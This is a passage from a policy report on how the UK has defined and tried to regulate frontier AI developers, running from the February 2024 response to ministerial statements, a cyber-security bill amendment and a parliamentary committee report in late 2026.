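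Neither text uses "frontier AI" or "general-purpose". "Most powerful" is another relative term. If read literally, it is stricter than "match or exceed" because it focuses on the few models at the very top. Labour also didn't say how to measure power, while the Conservative government had at least proposed compute and tests in its response.

The wordings differ in who would have had legal duties. The table gives only the most natural reading of each wording, because a manifesto is not a draft law.

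| Organisation | February 2024 response | Labour manifesto | King's Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a leading general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company with a general-purpose model some way behind | Depends on the thresholds | Probably not | Probably not |
| University developing a leading general-purpose model | Yes | No, it is not a company | Yes |
| Company with a powerful tool for designing proteins | Not at first | Unclear | Unclear |
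| Retailer using a leading model to rank job applicants | No | No | No |

The protein-design company is a doubtful case because its tool could be the most powerful of its kind. The February response excluded such tools for the moment by requiring a system to be general-purpose. Labour may have unintentionally widened the category by dropping that condition, but the party probably meant the same few companies as its predecessors and chose words that voters would understand.

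### Where the promise stood in late 2026

In October 2026 the government still had no agreed plan for regulating the most capable models. Breese (2026) reported in the openDemocracy news article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Four days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, announced more use of frontier AI in the government's cyber defences and plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also wrote that ministers had been working with AI companies and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, so that the AI Security Institute could test them. The word "retain" suggests that ministers did not take this access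 for granted. The statement does not mention a separate bill on frontier AI.

Narayan did, however, propose using a bill already going through Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water. He said ministers were considering how it could help address cyberattacks by AI and loss of control, for example through reporting of near misses. In the Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

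The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose was to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Others thought the amendment went much further. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an UnHerd article, that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with penalties for refusing. On her reading, a developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She objected that Parliament would have little chance to examine these powers.

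If Smith is right, the amendment applies to developers on a different basis from the one the February 2024 response proposed. Coverage would depend on who uses a model and how much an essential service relies on it, which is close to context-based regulation. The amendment might cover a modest open-weight model in a power station's control system, but it would not cover a leading model that no essential service used. The bill would address loss of control, one of the two risks the summit prioritised, without relying on a definition of the frontier.

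The bill was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The promise of 2024 remained unfulfilled. On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which found that Britain had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models, make companies report incidents, and halt a model's deployment. The AI Security Institute still depended on voluntary cooperation, as it had since 2023.

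The first gap the committee identified was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds, so where to draw the line was still undecided almost three years after the February 2024 response. The MPs also still conflated frontier AI with general-purpose AI, explaining in their summary that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. They recommended a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules, and Parliament would have to decide which developers the duty covered.

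On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he told the BBC that the United States and China dominated frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported the same concern about the newest models. His comments are hard to reconcile with the powers Smith saw in the cyber amendment, unless ministers wanted the option to demand tests in particular cases without a general duty.

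Reynolds's argument depends on how companies would react to a British law. Anderljung and colleagues had expected a country's rules to work across borders if they applied to the models people there could use, because companies want to keep their customers. Reynolds feared that companies would withhold their models instead. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

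These figures give Reynolds some support, since the region with the stricter law also had more delays. But the difference is only four percentage points, and the EU's other technology laws may explain part of it. Britain also had delays, without any law on frontier AI. However, Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies might be more willing to do without it. The access argument is a good reason to keep a British law close to the American and European ones. It is a weaker reason to have no law, because the leading developers already have to comply with the rules in California and the EU.
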